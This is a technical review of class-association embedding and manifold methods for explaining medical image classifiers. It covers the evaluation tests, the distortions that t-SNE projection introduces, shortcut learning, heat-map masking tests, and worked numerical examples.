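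They first project the eight-number codes to fewer dimensions with t-SNE and divide the result into overlapping areas. Within each area, the clustering method DBSCAN groups points that lie close together. Each group becomes a dot in a graph, and two dots are linked if they share a scan, which can happen because the areas overlap. The method resembles the prediction graphs of Liu and colleagues, but it divides scans by their position in the learned space instead of by their class probabilities.

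To find a route, they give each dot the average of its scans' eight-number codes, and each link a length equal to the distance between the averages at its ends. Dijkstra's algorithm then finds the shortest route from the dot nearest to the scan to a randomly chosen dot of the other class. Suppose tumour dot T has no direct link to normal dot N, but has one route through P, with link lengths 1 and 1.5, and another through Q, with lengths 0.8 and 2.2. The algorithm chooses the route through P because its total length is 2.5 and the other's is 3, even though Q is closer to T. The decoder then combines the patient's individual code with the average code of each dot on the route in turn, until the classifier labels the resulting image normal. The difference between this image and the original marks the tumour.

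Xie and colleagues tested the method on two public collections of brain scans in which experts had outlined the tumours. They scored predictions by dividing the area shared by the predicted and true tumours by the total area that either covered. If the prediction has 100 pixels, the true tumour has 120 and they share 80, the score is 80/140, or 0.57. They also compared the method with others that learn from image labels alone, including TS-CAM, which takes heat maps from a transformer.

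| Method | BraTS2020 | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Class-associated code of the reference scan, no path | 0.405 | 0.516 |
| Straight path, in steps of a tenth | 0.452 | 0.537 |
| Route through the graph | 0.637 | 0.579 |
| TS-CAM | 0.581 | 0.550 |

Class association embedding did worse than TS-CAM on both collections with a straight path and better on both with the graph. The graph helped much more on BraTS2020, which had 910 training images, than on BraTS2021, which had 4,538. This may be because a smaller collection leaves larger empty areas for a straight path to cross.

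The graph may not be the only reason the difference image is cleaner. The codes along its routes are averages over groups of scans, while a straight path leads to the code of one randomly chosen person. Averaging removes individual peculiarities, including any that training failed to keep out of c, and this alone could make the image cleaner. Comparing the graph's route with a straight path to an average normal code would show how much the route itself adds. The graph also contains distortions from t-SNE, so a missing link is not good evidence that two groups of scans are unconnected.

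### Class-association manifold learning

*Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models*, an open-access article published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in May 2026, presents the successor method, class-association manifold learning. It keeps the central idea of separating patterns common to a class from each individual's background, and it still generates altered versions of a sample to show what distinguishes one diagnosis from another.

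The method now treats both parts of the code as manifolds. The earlier c corresponds to a low-dimensional class-association sub-manifold, which SIAT describes as holding all the features relevant to the model's decisions and controlling nearly all of its behaviour. The earlier s corresponds to a high-dimensional sub-manifold for personal features that don't affect those decisions. SIAT's description is a strong claim about the classifier, because it implies that changing s freely would almost never change the label.

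The brain-tumour study used its graph mainly to find a good comparison image for one patient. In the 2026 article, a topology map is central to the method and represents the whole set of decision rules. A doctor can move across the map, generating examples along the way, to see what would have to change in a patient's scan for the model to reach a different diagnosis.

Besides chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the back of the eye, the tests also include OCT angiography (images of blood flow in the retina), electrocardiograms and gene expression profiles. An electrocardiogram is a series of voltages over time, and a gene expression profile is a list of activity levels with no natural order. The 2023 encoder, which detects patterns in small patches of an image, would need a different design for such a list. A generated gene profile is also harder to judge by eye than a generated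 scan, so the user would have to examine which values changed.

SIAT reports that the method compressed the models' decisions into eight dimensions with an accuracy loss of about 1 to 3 per cent. It says other explainable methods lose about ten times as much accuracy and use three to ten times as many dimensions. Taken literally, this means those methods would need 24 to 80 dimensions and lose 10 to 30 per cent. The result is very good compared with such methods, although three differences between class scores are enough to reproduce a four-class decision with no loss.

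A readout from the eight numbers can also disagree with the classifier fairly often while losing little accuracy. Suppose the classifier diagnoses 95 of 100 scans correctly and the readout gets 93 right. If the readout repeats all five of the classifier's mistakes and adds two more, the two agree on 98 scans. If their mistakes fall on entirely different scans, they disagree on twelve and agree on 88. The agreement score A distinguishes these cases, even though the loss of accuracy is 2 points in both.

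## How are smoothness and semantic coherence tested?

A reader exploring a manifold needs each code to control the decoded image as well as identify its class. The same code must also produce the same disease features in every eye, and small changes in the code must have small effects. A two-dimensional plot of the codes can add its own errors, so it needs separate checks.

### Separability

Separability is how well the code alone identifies the class. Xie and colleagues measured it by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the class-associated codes of the test images into ten parts. For each part, they trained a random forest on the other nine and tested it on that part. They did the same with ICAM-reg's attribute codes.

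The table shows both results and those of the class-swap test as percentages. CAE stands for class association embedding, and "largest class" is the accuracy of giving every test image the most common label.

| Dataset | Largest class | Separability, CAE | Separability, ICAM-reg | Class swap, CAE | Class swap, ICAM-reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 25.0 | 95.6 | 59.6 | 92.3 | 60.0 |
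| Brain scans, first collection | 50.0 | 97.0 | 84.3 | 88.8 | 37.3 |
| Brain scans, second collection | 84.3 | 97.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 15.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 62.5 | 90.9 | 88.6 | 91.8 | 38.0 |
| Faces, male or female | 50.1 | 96.4 | 88.0 | 98.5 | 82.2 |

The retinal baseline applies only if the forest classified scans into all four classes. It very likely did, because labelling every scan abnormal would score 75 per cent on a two-way test of normal against abnormal, well above ICAM-reg's 59.6 per cent.

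Class association embedding has a large, clear advantage on the retinal scans. On the chest X-rays, its advantage is 2.3 points, or about 14 of the 624 test images. The standard deviation of accuracy across the ten parts was 2.5 points for class association embedding and 3.0 for ICAM-reg, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

A random forest can separate classes well even when each class is split into many regions. Suppose the code is one number, with normal scans between 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and 4 and 5, and drusen scans between 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6. A forest can learn all five thresholds and classify nearly every scan correctly, but a path between two normal regions, from 0.5 to 4.5, changes diagnosis four times. If the scans were spread evenly over the six intervals, a single threshold would classify at most two-thirds correctly. Reporting a linear readout's accuracy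 next to the forest's would therefore reveal the fragmentation. The same forest trained on the classifier's own class probabilities would be a useful baseline.

### The class-swap test

The forest tests whether the code reveals the class, and the class-swap test checks whether the code controls it. If y_B is the class of image B, the success rate is

S = P( b(G(c_B, s_A)) = y_B ),

the probability that the classifier b assigns B's class to an image decoded from B's class-associated code and A's individual code. Xie and colleagues computed S on test images from different classes, using the ResNet50 they wanted to explain as the judge.

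A method can do well on one of these properties and poorly on the other. In the second brain-scan collection, the forest classified 95.8 per cent of ICAM-reg's codes correctly, but only 15.7 per cent of its swaps produced the intended label. The attribute code evidently contained the class, but a healthy attribute code may have been unable to remove a tumour that the content code still contained.

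The class sizes suggest another reason for the low scores. Normal scans make up 302 of the 1,925 test images in this collection, which is also 15.7 per cent. If each test image received one code from the other class and the classifier labelled every synthetic image "tumour", that share of the swaps would succeed. For the chest X-rays, the same calculation gives 37.5 per cent, and ICAM-reg scored 38.0. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the classifier labelled almost all of ICAM-reg's synthetic images abnormal, whichever code they contained. In that case, the low scores could partly reflect flaws in the generated images. A simple control would be to decode each image from its own two codes and count how often the label changes.

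Reporting each direction separately would also help. In their 2023 preprint, Xie and colleagues did this for the retinal scans, using a ResNet50 that classified 94.5 per cent of real scans correctly. It assigned the intended disease to 92.64 per cent of normal scans that received a disease code, and labelled as normal 93.73 per cent of diseased scans that received a normal code. These rates are close to the classifier's accuracy on real scans, so there was little room for improvement. Four classes allow twelve directed swaps, however, and these rates cover only the six that involve normal scans, not the six between two diseases. If the first six succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the other six only 86.6 per cent, the average would still be 92.3 per cent.

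A code can be poor even if every swap succeeds. For example, c might contain only the class name and the decoder might draw the same lesion every time, in which case the manifold would have no subtypes. The decoder could also ignore s and return the same drusen scan for every eye. Detecting this second failure requires checking that the anatomy of eye A is still recognisable, for example by asking a grader to match each synthetic scan to its source.

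### Semantic coherence

Semantic coherence requires a class-associated code to produce similar features in different eyes, not just the same label. For example, a code that produces three tall mounds in one eye should produce similar mounds in other eyes, not one flat deposit that the classifier also labels as drusen.

Xie and colleagues tested this by combining the class-associated code of one retinal scan with the individual codes of seven others. They repeated this with several class-associated codes and judged that the disease features stayed similar across the seven eyes. In other examples, they saw white, block-like objects carry over between brain scans, cloudy patches between chest X-rays, and beards and eye make-up between faces. This is reasonable evidence that the codes correspond to visible features, but it rests on a few published images, and nobody scored them.

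A measured version would need a feature that a person or program can quantify without using the model's own encoder. The encoder is unsuitable because training explicitly rewarded it for recovering the same code from different eyes. For drusen, the feature could be the height of the tallest mound, measured by a separate segmentation program or by graders who don't know which code produced which scan. The experimenter would choose class-associated codes and individual codes at random, decode every combination and calculate

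R = V_between / (V_between + V_within).

V_between is the variance of the average height across class-associated codes, and V_within is the average variance in height among scans that share a class-associated code. R is close to 1 if the class-associated code determines the height and close to 0 if the individual code does.

Suppose one drusen code gives heights of 4, 5 and 6 in three eyes, and another gives 9, 10 and 11. The averages are 5 and 10, so V_between is 6.25. V_within is 0.67, and R is 0.90. If the first code instead gives 3, 5 and 10 in the same three eyes, and the second gives 4, 6 and 11, V_between is only 0.25 and V_within is 8.67, so R is 0.03. In the second case, the eye's individual code accounts for nearly all of the variation in height. Both cases would pass a class-swap test, since every image contains a mound.

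The codes in such a test must come from the same class. If half were normal and half drusen, R could be high just because the decoder draws mounds for one class and none for the other. A decoder that draws one standard lesion would also fail the within-class test, since V_between would be close to zero. Swelling may legitimately look different in an eye with a thin retina than in one with a thick retina, so an R slightly below 1 would not necessarily indicate a fault.

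### Smoothness

On a smooth manifold, a small move produces a small change in the decoded image and in the classifier's output. Xie and colleagues designed the code-recovery losses partly to secure this property, and tested it by generating codes that belong to no real scan. They generated these codes with SMOTE, which in its standard form picks a random point on the straight line between a code and a nearby code of the same class. They generated 2,000 codes for each retinal class from the test scans, combined each with the same individual code and ran the classifier on the resulting images. The classifier assigned the intended class to 93.44 per cent of the images for normal, 97.20 per cent for CNV, 94.11 per cent for DME and 97.58 per cent for drusen.

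These results show that points between codes of one class usually belong to the same class. This is useful for someone exploring the manifold, but it is better evidence of the shape of each region than of smoothness. If a decoder drew small mounds for every code in the left half of the drusen region and huge ones for every code in the right half, all the interpolated codes would keep their label despite the abrupt jump in size. A smooth map could still fail the test if one class formed a crescent around another, because some lines between the crescent's two ends would cross the other class.

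A further limitation is that all 8,000 images use a single individual code and so show the same eye, while the regions may have different boundaries in other eyes. The test scans also supply only 250 starting codes per class, and 2,000 points interpolated between them provide much less evidence than 2,000 new patients would. Repeating the test with a few hundred individual codes would require no further training.

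Xie and colleagues also followed straight paths between codes of different classes and found that the classifier's probability changed continuously and in one direction. Continuity is a weak result, since the encoder, decoder and classifier all compute continuous functions. Change in only one direction rules out repeated changes of diagnosis like those in the one-number example, at least on the paths examined, but the probability could still change very abruptly.

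Another check does not use the decoder. In the 2023 preprint, Xie and colleagues projected the codes of real test scans with PCA and looked at scans along three lines outward from the centre of the normal class. The lesions grew steadily along each line, although the scans came from different people. This supports a gradual arrangement of the codes, but they again judged the growth by eye.

### A stricter test of smoothness

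A local Lipschitz estimate measures how steep the map is. For a function F and a code c, it is

L(c) = max ‖F(c′) − F(c)‖ / ‖c′ − c‖,

where the maximum is over codes c′ within a small distance r of c. F can be the decoded image, a measurement such as mound height, or the classifier's probability. A low value means that no small move near c has a large effect.

The table compares three invented manifolds along a path of length 1 from a normal code to a drusen code. Each cell gives the probability of drusen, then the height of the decoded mound.

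| Position on the path | Gradual change | Abrupt classifier | Abrupt decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05; 0 | 0.05; 0 | 0.05; 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20; 2 | 0.06; 2 | 0.06; 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.40; 4 | 0.07; 4 | 0.07; 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.60; 6 | 0.93; 6 | 0.93; 9.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.80; 8 | 0.94; 8 | 0.94; 9.9 |
| 1 | 0.95; 10 | 0.95; 10 | 0.95; 10 |

The probability rises steadily in all three cases. With gradual change, the largest rise in one step is 0.20, so the estimate is 0.20/0.2 = 1. In the other two cases it is 0.86/0.2 = 4.3. Estimates from the mound height distinguish these two cases. The estimate is 10 for the abrupt classifier, the same as for gradual change, because the mound grows evenly and only the classifier's response is sudden. For the abrupt decoder it is 9.4/0.2 = 47. The distinction matters because a faithful map should show an abrupt change in the classifier, while an abrupt decoder is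 a defect of the map.

Smaller steps show whether a steep stretch is really a jump. If the whole rise of 9.4 happens within a step of 0.05, the estimate increases to 188. An estimate that keeps growing as the steps shrink indicates a jump for practical purposes, and one that levels off indicates a steep slope.

Moving a code in random directions will usually miss the direction in which the image changes fastest. If the image changes along only one direction in an eight-dimensional space, a random direction typically shows only about 35 per cent of the steepest slope, since 1/√8 is about 0.35. A better method is to move each of the eight numbers slightly in turn and record how much every pixel changes per unit of movement. These rates form a matrix with one column per number, and its largest singular value is the greatest change in the image per unit of movement in any direction.

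The estimates also depend on the scale of the codes. Multiplying every code by ten, and adjusting the decoder to match, divides every estimate by ten without changing the images. To compare two manifolds, one could divide all distances by the typical distance between neighbouring codes. The comparison should include points in the gaps between classes.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Most readers see a manifold only as a two-dimensional plot. Projecting eight dimensions onto two inevitably distorts some distances, as Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage*, a survey of 133 papers on the reliability of such plots. They found that researchers have put much more effort into inventing projection techniques than into evaluating or interpreting them.

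Two standard measures compare each point's neighbours before and after projection. Trustworthiness falls when the plot puts strangers next to each other, and continuity falls when it separates true neighbours. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) gives the formulas for N points and neighbourhoods of size k:

T(k) = 1 − 2/(Nk(2N − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ_{j∈Uᵢ} (r(i, j) − k)

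C(k) = 1 − 2/(Nk(2N − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σ_{j∈Vᵢ} (r̂(i, j) − k)

Uᵢ contains the points that are among the k nearest to point i on the plot but not in the original space. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is i's nearest neighbour in the original space, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Vᵢ contains the points that are among the k nearest to i in the original space but not on the plot, and r̂(i, j) is j's rank by distance from i on the plot. The fraction in front scales the result to between 0 and 1.

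With ten scans and k = 2, the fraction is 2/260, or 1/130. If the plot's only false neighbour is one scan's original seventh-nearest neighbour, the penalty is 7 − 2 = 5 and T is 1 − 5/130, or 0.96. If all ten scans have one false neighbour of this kind, T falls to 0.62. In the worst case, each scan has its two most distant scans beside it, with ranks 8 and 9. The total penalty is then 10 × (6 + 7) = 130, and T is zero.

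These measures help readers judge whether two neighbouring points have similar codes. They compare the plot only with the eight numbers, not with the scans or the classifier, so they don't test whether the codes are any good. They are also of little use for judging the distances between clusters. Researchers disagree about whether they are the best choice. Chicco, Melzi and colleagues (2026) recommend their own measure for UMAP plots in *The advantages of our proposed Saturn coefficient over continuity and trustworthiness*.

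### When classes are not clusters

Many researchers judge a plot by how clearly it separates the labelled classes, which can favour distorted plots. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) includes a dataset with six class labels but probably only about three clusters. An accurate plot of that dataset should mix some of the classes, even though separating all six would look better.

Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not clusters*, therefore compare how well the classes separate on the plot with how well they separated originally. *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) summarises the two resulting measures. Label-Trustworthiness penalises a plot for failing to separate classes that were well separated in the data, and Label-Continuity penalises it for separating them more than the data did. If a and a′ are the separation of a pair of classes before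 and after projection, each on a scale from 0 to 1, the measures are

Label-Trustworthiness = 1 − average of max(0, a − a′)

Label-Continuity = 1 − average of max(0, a′ − a),

with the averages taken over all pairs of classes.

Suppose the separation between drusen and CNV rises from 0.3 among the eight-number codes to 0.8 on the plot, and the separation between normal and DME falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The other four pairs of retinal classes stay the same. Label-Continuity is 1 − 0.5/6, or 0.92, and Label-Trustworthiness is 1 − 0.3/6, or 0.95. The wider gap between drusen and CNV would have counted as an improvement under a plain separation score. In quantitative tests, Jeon, Kuo and colleagues found that their measures identified loss of cluster structure more accurately than ordinary trustworthiness and continuity.

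A class-based score still can't explain why an individual scan lies among scans of another class. A drusen scan may lie among CNV scans because the plot is distorted, the label is wrong, or the eye shows signs of both diseases. *KG-Neighbor* (2026) makes the same argument about any point whose label differs from those of its neighbours, and recommends looking at the original input to interpret such cases.

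### False gaps and false clusters

t-SNE and UMAP create several recognisable kinds of distortion. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* lists exaggerated differences between clusters, lost differences in density, and apparent trajectories that don't exist in the data. The last of these is especially relevant to disease maps, where a reader may take a trail of points for the course of a disease. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a t-SNE plot is not a reliable guide to how strongly the original data cluster.

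A plot can distort distances and still be informative. Critics had called t-SNE and UMAP plots of single cells as arbitrary as points forced into the shape of an elephant. In their reply, *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) agreed that the plots don't preserve distances, but found that the plots preserve useful information about neighbourhoods and classes.

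t-SNE and UMAP often start from random positions, so running them again can expose some problems. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some datasets. On others, the plots were extremely stable even though they were fitting noise, so a stable plot isn't necessarily right. Another useful check is to change the data slightly. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) points out that the usual measures score one plot of one dataset, and don't show how much the score would change if the data were slightly different.

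Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, trace many misleading features to jumps in the projection. Because t-SNE has no formula for placing an input, there is normally no function whose continuity one could test. Liu, Ma and Zhong construct one by keeping the finished plot fixed and adding a single new input x. With many points on the plot, one more would hardly move the others. The new input goes to

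f(x) = argmin_y L(y; x),

the position y that minimises L, the part of the projection's loss that depends on the new point.

The loss has a local minimum in each cluster. As x moves gradually from the drusen cluster to the CNV cluster, the CNV minimum deepens relative to the drusen minimum. When it becomes the lower of the two, the position of x jumps across the gap, even though the input has changed only slightly. An intermediate scan lands inside one of the clusters, so it looks like a clear case. This could hide the overlap between drusen and early CNV that clinicians want to see. An empty gap on a t-SNE plot is therefore weak evidence of a gap between the codes.

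A different kind of jump breaks continuous data into false clusters. It occurs mainly when t-SNE is run with a low perplexity, the setting that controls roughly how many neighbours it uses for each point. The loss then has many local minima, and similar inputs can end up in different ones.

Each kind of jump has its own diagnostic score. The perturbation score moves input xᵢ by a fixed length δ in several directions e and records the largest movement on the plot,

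max_e ‖f(xᵢ + δe) − f(xᵢ)‖.

A high score identifies a point that looks settled in its cluster but would jump elsewhere after a moderate change. The singularity score is 1/h, where h is the smallest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives at the point's position. It measures how flat the loss is around that position in its flattest direction. If the curvature in that direction falls from 1 to 0.01, the score rises from 1 to 100, and the same slight push moves the point 100 times as far.

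Liu, Ma and Zhong tested the perturbation score on a t-SNE plot of CIFAR-10 features from a trained image classifier, after adding photographs of textures that belong to none of its classes. Many of the textures landed inside the ordinary clusters. The score separated them from genuine members with an area under the curve of 0.75, so a randomly chosen texture scored higher than a randomly chosen genuine image about 75 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to select points for inspection, but not to discard them automatically. The researchers used the singularity score to choose the perplexity for single-cell data and for a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled into a spiral. At low perplexity, t-SNE broke the sheet into false pieces, and raising the perplexity lowered the scores.

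The projection causes these jumps, which can occur even if the eight-dimensional manifold is smooth. A Lipschitz estimate on the codes and a perturbation score on the plot would therefore check different things, and a reader needs both before interpreting a gap.

### Which classes can realistic changes connect?

The tests so far mostly average over classes, but a map of a classifier also implies that some pairs of classes are easier to connect than others. Zaidi, Bobek and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Counterfactual Transition Graphs* for six hand movements, recorded by a glove that tracks 20 finger joints. Their graph has a dot for each movement and a link for each of the 15 pairs. Each link's weight is the share of successful attempts to change one movement into the other.

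Zaidi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair, with an average accuracy of 97 per cent, and chose three typical recordings of each movement as starting points. They then used four methods to edit these recordings until the classifier changed its label, making 13,500 attempts in total. Two methods, which the researchers call gradient-based, optimised the recording or weakened part of its signal. The other two replaced segments with segments from real recordings of the target movement.

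The gradient-based methods succeeded 84 and 83 per cent of the time, compared with 19 and 30 per cent for the replacement methods, but many of the gradient-based successes were unrealistic. Zaidi and colleagues measured realism by the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest typical recording of the target movement, which expresses distance in units of the data's spread. Successful edits between moving a clothes peg and turning a large cube anticlockwise ended 23.5 units away on average, compared with about 3 for edits between touching the fingertips and turning the small cube. Almost all the large distances came from the gradient-based methods.

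The same problem could affect a class-swap test. A decoder might change the label reliably by producing images that don't look like any real patient's, so a high success rate needs to be read alongside a measure of realism. The discriminator in class association embedding should discourage such images, but the success rates don't measure how well this worked.

Attempts to change one class into another tended to succeed less often when the classifier distinguished the two more accurately. It distinguished moving the peg from touching the fingertips with 98.5 per cent accuracy, and 8 per cent of attempts to change one into the other succeeded. It distinguished moving the peg from turning the small cube clockwise with 90.4 per cent accuracy, and 42 per cent of attempts succeeded. Over all 15 pairs, the rank correlation between accuracy and success rate was −0.37.

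This makes sense if the movements that are easiest to tell apart are also the least alike, leaving few realistic recordings between them. But the evidence for a general rule is weak, because the correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.18) and depends heavily on the clothes peg movement. Leaving out the five pairs that involve it reduces the correlation to about −0.12.

The weights also depend on the choice of editing methods. The replacement methods ran with nine settings each, so they account for 90 per cent of the attempts. If all four methods counted equally, the success rates would range from 30 to 70 per cent instead of 8 to 56 per cent, although the order of the pairs would stay broadly similar. For some pairs, the gradient-based methods nearly always succeeded while the replacement methods nearly always failed. Zaidi and colleagues recommend reporting such links as dependent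 on the method.

A graph of this kind would also be useful for testing a class-associated manifold. For the four retinal classes, a researcher could decode many paths between each of the six pairs of classes and record how often the label changes, whether the path enters a third class, and how far the images stray from real scans. The graph would describe how a single classifier connects all of its classes, whereas the graph of hand movements combines 15 separate classifiers.

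## Does the manifold describe the classifier or the data?

A manifold can pass every test of smoothness and coherence without describing the classifier. An encoder and decoder trained on doctors' diagnoses learn how diseased eyes differ from healthy ones. The classifier may rely on only some of those differences, or on something unrelated to the disease, such as a mark that one scanner prints in the corner of its images. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the classifier does, so a manifold that describes the disease accurately can still be an unfaithful explanation of the classifier.

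Real classifiers take such shortcuts. Vasconcellos et al. (2025) describe work by DeGrave and colleagues on classifiers that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images often came from different sources, and the classifiers tended to exploit the differences between those sources. A map of how COVID-19 changes the lungs would not have revealed this shortcut.

### An invented shortcut

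Suppose a collection has 500 drusen scans and 500 normal ones. One scanner prints a white tick in the corner of each scan, and most of the drusen patients attend the clinic that owns it, so the tick appears on 450 drusen scans and 50 normal ones. A classifier learns to ignore the retina and label a scan "drusen" only if it has a tick, which makes it right 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose we learn two manifolds from the true labels, and both have perfect decoders. In the first, the class-associated code records only the mounds and the tick stays in the individual code, while in the second the class-associated code records both the mounds and the tick.

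| | Code records mounds only | Code records mounds and tick |
|---|---|---|
| True class can be read from the code | 100% | 100% |
| Classifier's label can be read from the code | 90% | 100% |
| Class swaps that succeed | 10% | 90% |

The class-swap test shows that the first manifold's codes do not control the classifier's decision. When a ticked drusen scan receives a normal code, the mounds disappear but the tick remains, and the classifier still outputs "drusen". The high swap rates of class association embedding, such as 92.3 per cent on retinal scans, are therefore evidence that its codes control something the classifier responds to.

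The test doesn't reveal the problem with the second manifold, whose swaps succeed 90 per cent of the time, as often as the classifier is right about real scans. But someone who sees the mounds and the tick appear together will naturally conclude that the classifier detects mounds. To discover that this is wrong, they would have to erase the tick and leave the mounds.

Training would probably produce the second manifold. If the tick stayed in the individual code, 90 per cent of the synthetic normal scans made from drusen eyes would have a tick, compared with 10 per cent of real normal scans. The discriminator could use this difference to recognise synthetic images, and the realism loss would then push the tick into the class-associated code.

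### Which labels trained the reported manifolds?

Class association embedding is meant to work from the classifier's inputs and outputs, so its training labels should come from the classifier. In their 2024 paper, however, Xie and colleagues train the discriminator's class output, D_c, on real images and their classes. The instructions for xrt11's public code tell users to sort the training images by label and mention the black-box model only at the later step of making heat maps. The reported manifolds were therefore almost certainly learned from the dataset's labels.

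In the 2023 preprint, the ResNet50 used to evaluate the synthetic images was also the classifier that the heat maps were meant to explain. Xie and colleagues suggest that synthetic images the classifier assigned to a class other than the intended one could be fed back into training to improve the explanation, but they don't report testing this. They say their main limitation is that it remains unknown whether the embedding fully represents the model's behaviour.

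One test in the preprint also leaves out the most informative scans, those that the ResNet50 mislabelled. Xie and colleagues took class-associated codes only from correctly labelled test scans and combined each with the individual codes of ten other correctly labelled scans. The ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 94.31 per cent of the resulting images. But the classifier's labels match the true labels on the scans used, so a manifold that described either the classifier or the data could do well.

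The 2024 paper offers the option of using the target classifier as D_c. This would tie the manifold to the classifier, but the decoder could then learn only from gradients that pass through the classifier. The user would therefore need the classifier's files, not just its inputs and outputs.

A simpler change is to keep D_c as a separate network and train it on the classifier's labels. This takes one query per training image, or 32,000 for the retinal scans. The new labels may make little difference, though, because networks often fit their training images almost perfectly. If the ResNet50 mislabelled one in a thousand of its training scans, only 32 labels would change. Scans the classifier never trained on would be more useful, because it makes more mistakes on them. D_c could also learn to match the classifier's probabilities, which can differ between two scans with the same label.

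Neither the abstract of *Bridging the interpretability gap for medical artificial intelligence models* nor SIAT's notice gives the source of the 2026 method's training labels. SIAT presents the manifold as faithful both to the AI's decisions and to the natural laws underlying the data, but those aims conflict wherever the classifier is wrong. The reported accuracy loss of 1 to 3 per cent doesn't show which of the two the manifold follows. In the tick example, a manifold that missed the classifier's only rule would raise accuracy from 90 to 100 per cent.

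### Evidence from heat maps

The heat maps provide more direct evidence about the classifier, because scoring them requires running it. Xie and colleagues rank the pixels of a test image by their heat-map values and replace the 7-by-7-pixel patch around the highest-ranked pixel with random values. They repeat this down the ranking and record the classifier's probability for the image's true class after each step. If the heat map highlights the evidence that the classifier uses, the probability should fall quickly.

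The main score is the area over the perturbation curve,

AOPC = (1/KN) Σ_{p=1}^{N} Σ_{i=1}^{K} [F(X_{i,0}) − F(X_{i,p})],

where K is the number of images, N is the number of patches, X_{i,p} is image i with p patches covered, and F is the probability of the true class. A second score, the peak degradation, is the largest average fall at any number of patches.

Suppose the probability for one scan starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.80, 0.40 and 0.20 as three patches cover it. The total falls are 0.15, 0.55 and 0.75, so the AOPC is 0.48 and the peak degradation is 0.75. If another heat map ranks the same patches in a worse order and the probabilities are 0.90, 0.85 and 0.20, the peak is still 0.75 but the AOPC is 0.30.

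Xie and colleagues compared class association embedding (CAE) with nine other methods: LIME, StylEx, ICAM-reg, TS-CAM, four gradient-based methods, and LAGAN, which generates counterfactuals by masking key areas.

| Dataset | AOPC, CAE | AOPC, next best | Peak, CAE | Peak, next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.571 | 0.513 (LIME) | 0.708 | 0.682 (LIME) |
| Brain scans, first collection | 0.116 | 0.105 (LAGAN) | 0.182 | 0.153 (ICAM-reg) |
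| Brain scans, second collection | 0.605 | 0.584 (StylEx) | 0.689 | 0.681 (LIME) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.917 | 0.912 (LAGAN) | 0.968 | 0.963 (LAGAN) |
| Faces | 0.293 | 0.274 (LAGAN) | 0.422 | 0.419 (ICAM-reg) |

Most of the margins are small. On the chest X-rays, covering the patches chosen by CAE lowered the probability by an average of only half a percentage point more than covering those chosen by LAGAN. Xie and colleagues don't report how many images they scored or how much the scores varied, so this difference may be due to chance. It is more convincing that CAE had the highest AOPC on all five datasets. If all ten methods were equally good and the datasets were independent, the chance of CAE doing so would be one in 100,000.

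The scores show that the decoder tends to change regions that matter to these particular ResNet50 classifiers. One would expect the same from a map of the disease if the classifiers had learned to recognise it, as their accuracy suggests. The comparison doesn't show what would happen with a classifier that had learned a shortcut. AOPC also tracks the true class, so when the classifier mislabels a scan, AOPC doesn't directly test an explanation of the classifier's label.

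### Are masked images a fair test?

The usual objection to this procedure is that a retinal scan covered with patches of random noise is unlike anything in the classifier's training set, so the probability may fall because the patches look strange rather than because they hide evidence. Xie and colleagues similarly criticise perturbation methods such as LIME for filling in the covered parts with arbitrary values, but their own evaluation has the same weakness.

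The problem affects their main example of a misleading heat map, in which LIME highlights a patch outside the retina. They call the patch a false positive because it contains no tissue. If the classifier does use that part of the image, the heat map is accurate about the classifier, even if the patch is irrelevant to the disease. If the slight fall in probability came from the act of covering the patch, rather than from hiding what was there, the same effect could contribute to every score in the table.

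The ranking of methods may be right even if the absolute scores are not, because every method is tested with the same kind of mask. However, the masks do not necessarily affect all methods equally. Unless the program corrects for overlap, a heat map with scattered peaks adds noise to more of the image, since two patches centred on neighbouring pixels cover 56 pixels together, while two patches far apart cover 98. Covering randomly chosen patches with the same total area would show how much of the fall comes from the noise.

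Another reply is to use the insertion test of Petsiuk and colleagues, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. The test starts from a baseline such as a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked features first. If the heat map is good, the prediction should rise quickly. Blurred scans are also unusual, but in a different way, so a method that does well on both tests is more credible. Researchers can also retrain the classifier on masked images so that masks are no longer unusual inputs, but the result then applies to the retrained classifier, not the original.

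### How generated images can mislead

A decoder avoids noise patches by replacing a lesion with realistic tissue, but it adds a second network whose behaviour nobody fully understands. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object that such methods explain one black box with another. When a generated image changes the label, it is hard to tell whether the edit to the image reflects the classifier's boundary, what the generator learned about realistic images, or an accident of the search.

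A generated image can contain information that a person can't see. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) showed this in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* with a network that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. The reconstructed photographs included details, such as skylights on roofs, that were not visible in the maps. Because the training loss rewarded recovering the original photograph, the network had learned to hide the missing details in the map as a faint, fine-grained pattern.

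The cycle loss of class association embedding could leave similar traces of the mounds in a normal-looking scan, and the classifier might react to these traces instead of the visible retina. One could check by slightly blurring the synthetic scans, or adding weak noise, before classifying them. If their labels change much more often than those of real scans treated the same way, faint patterns are probably affecting the result.

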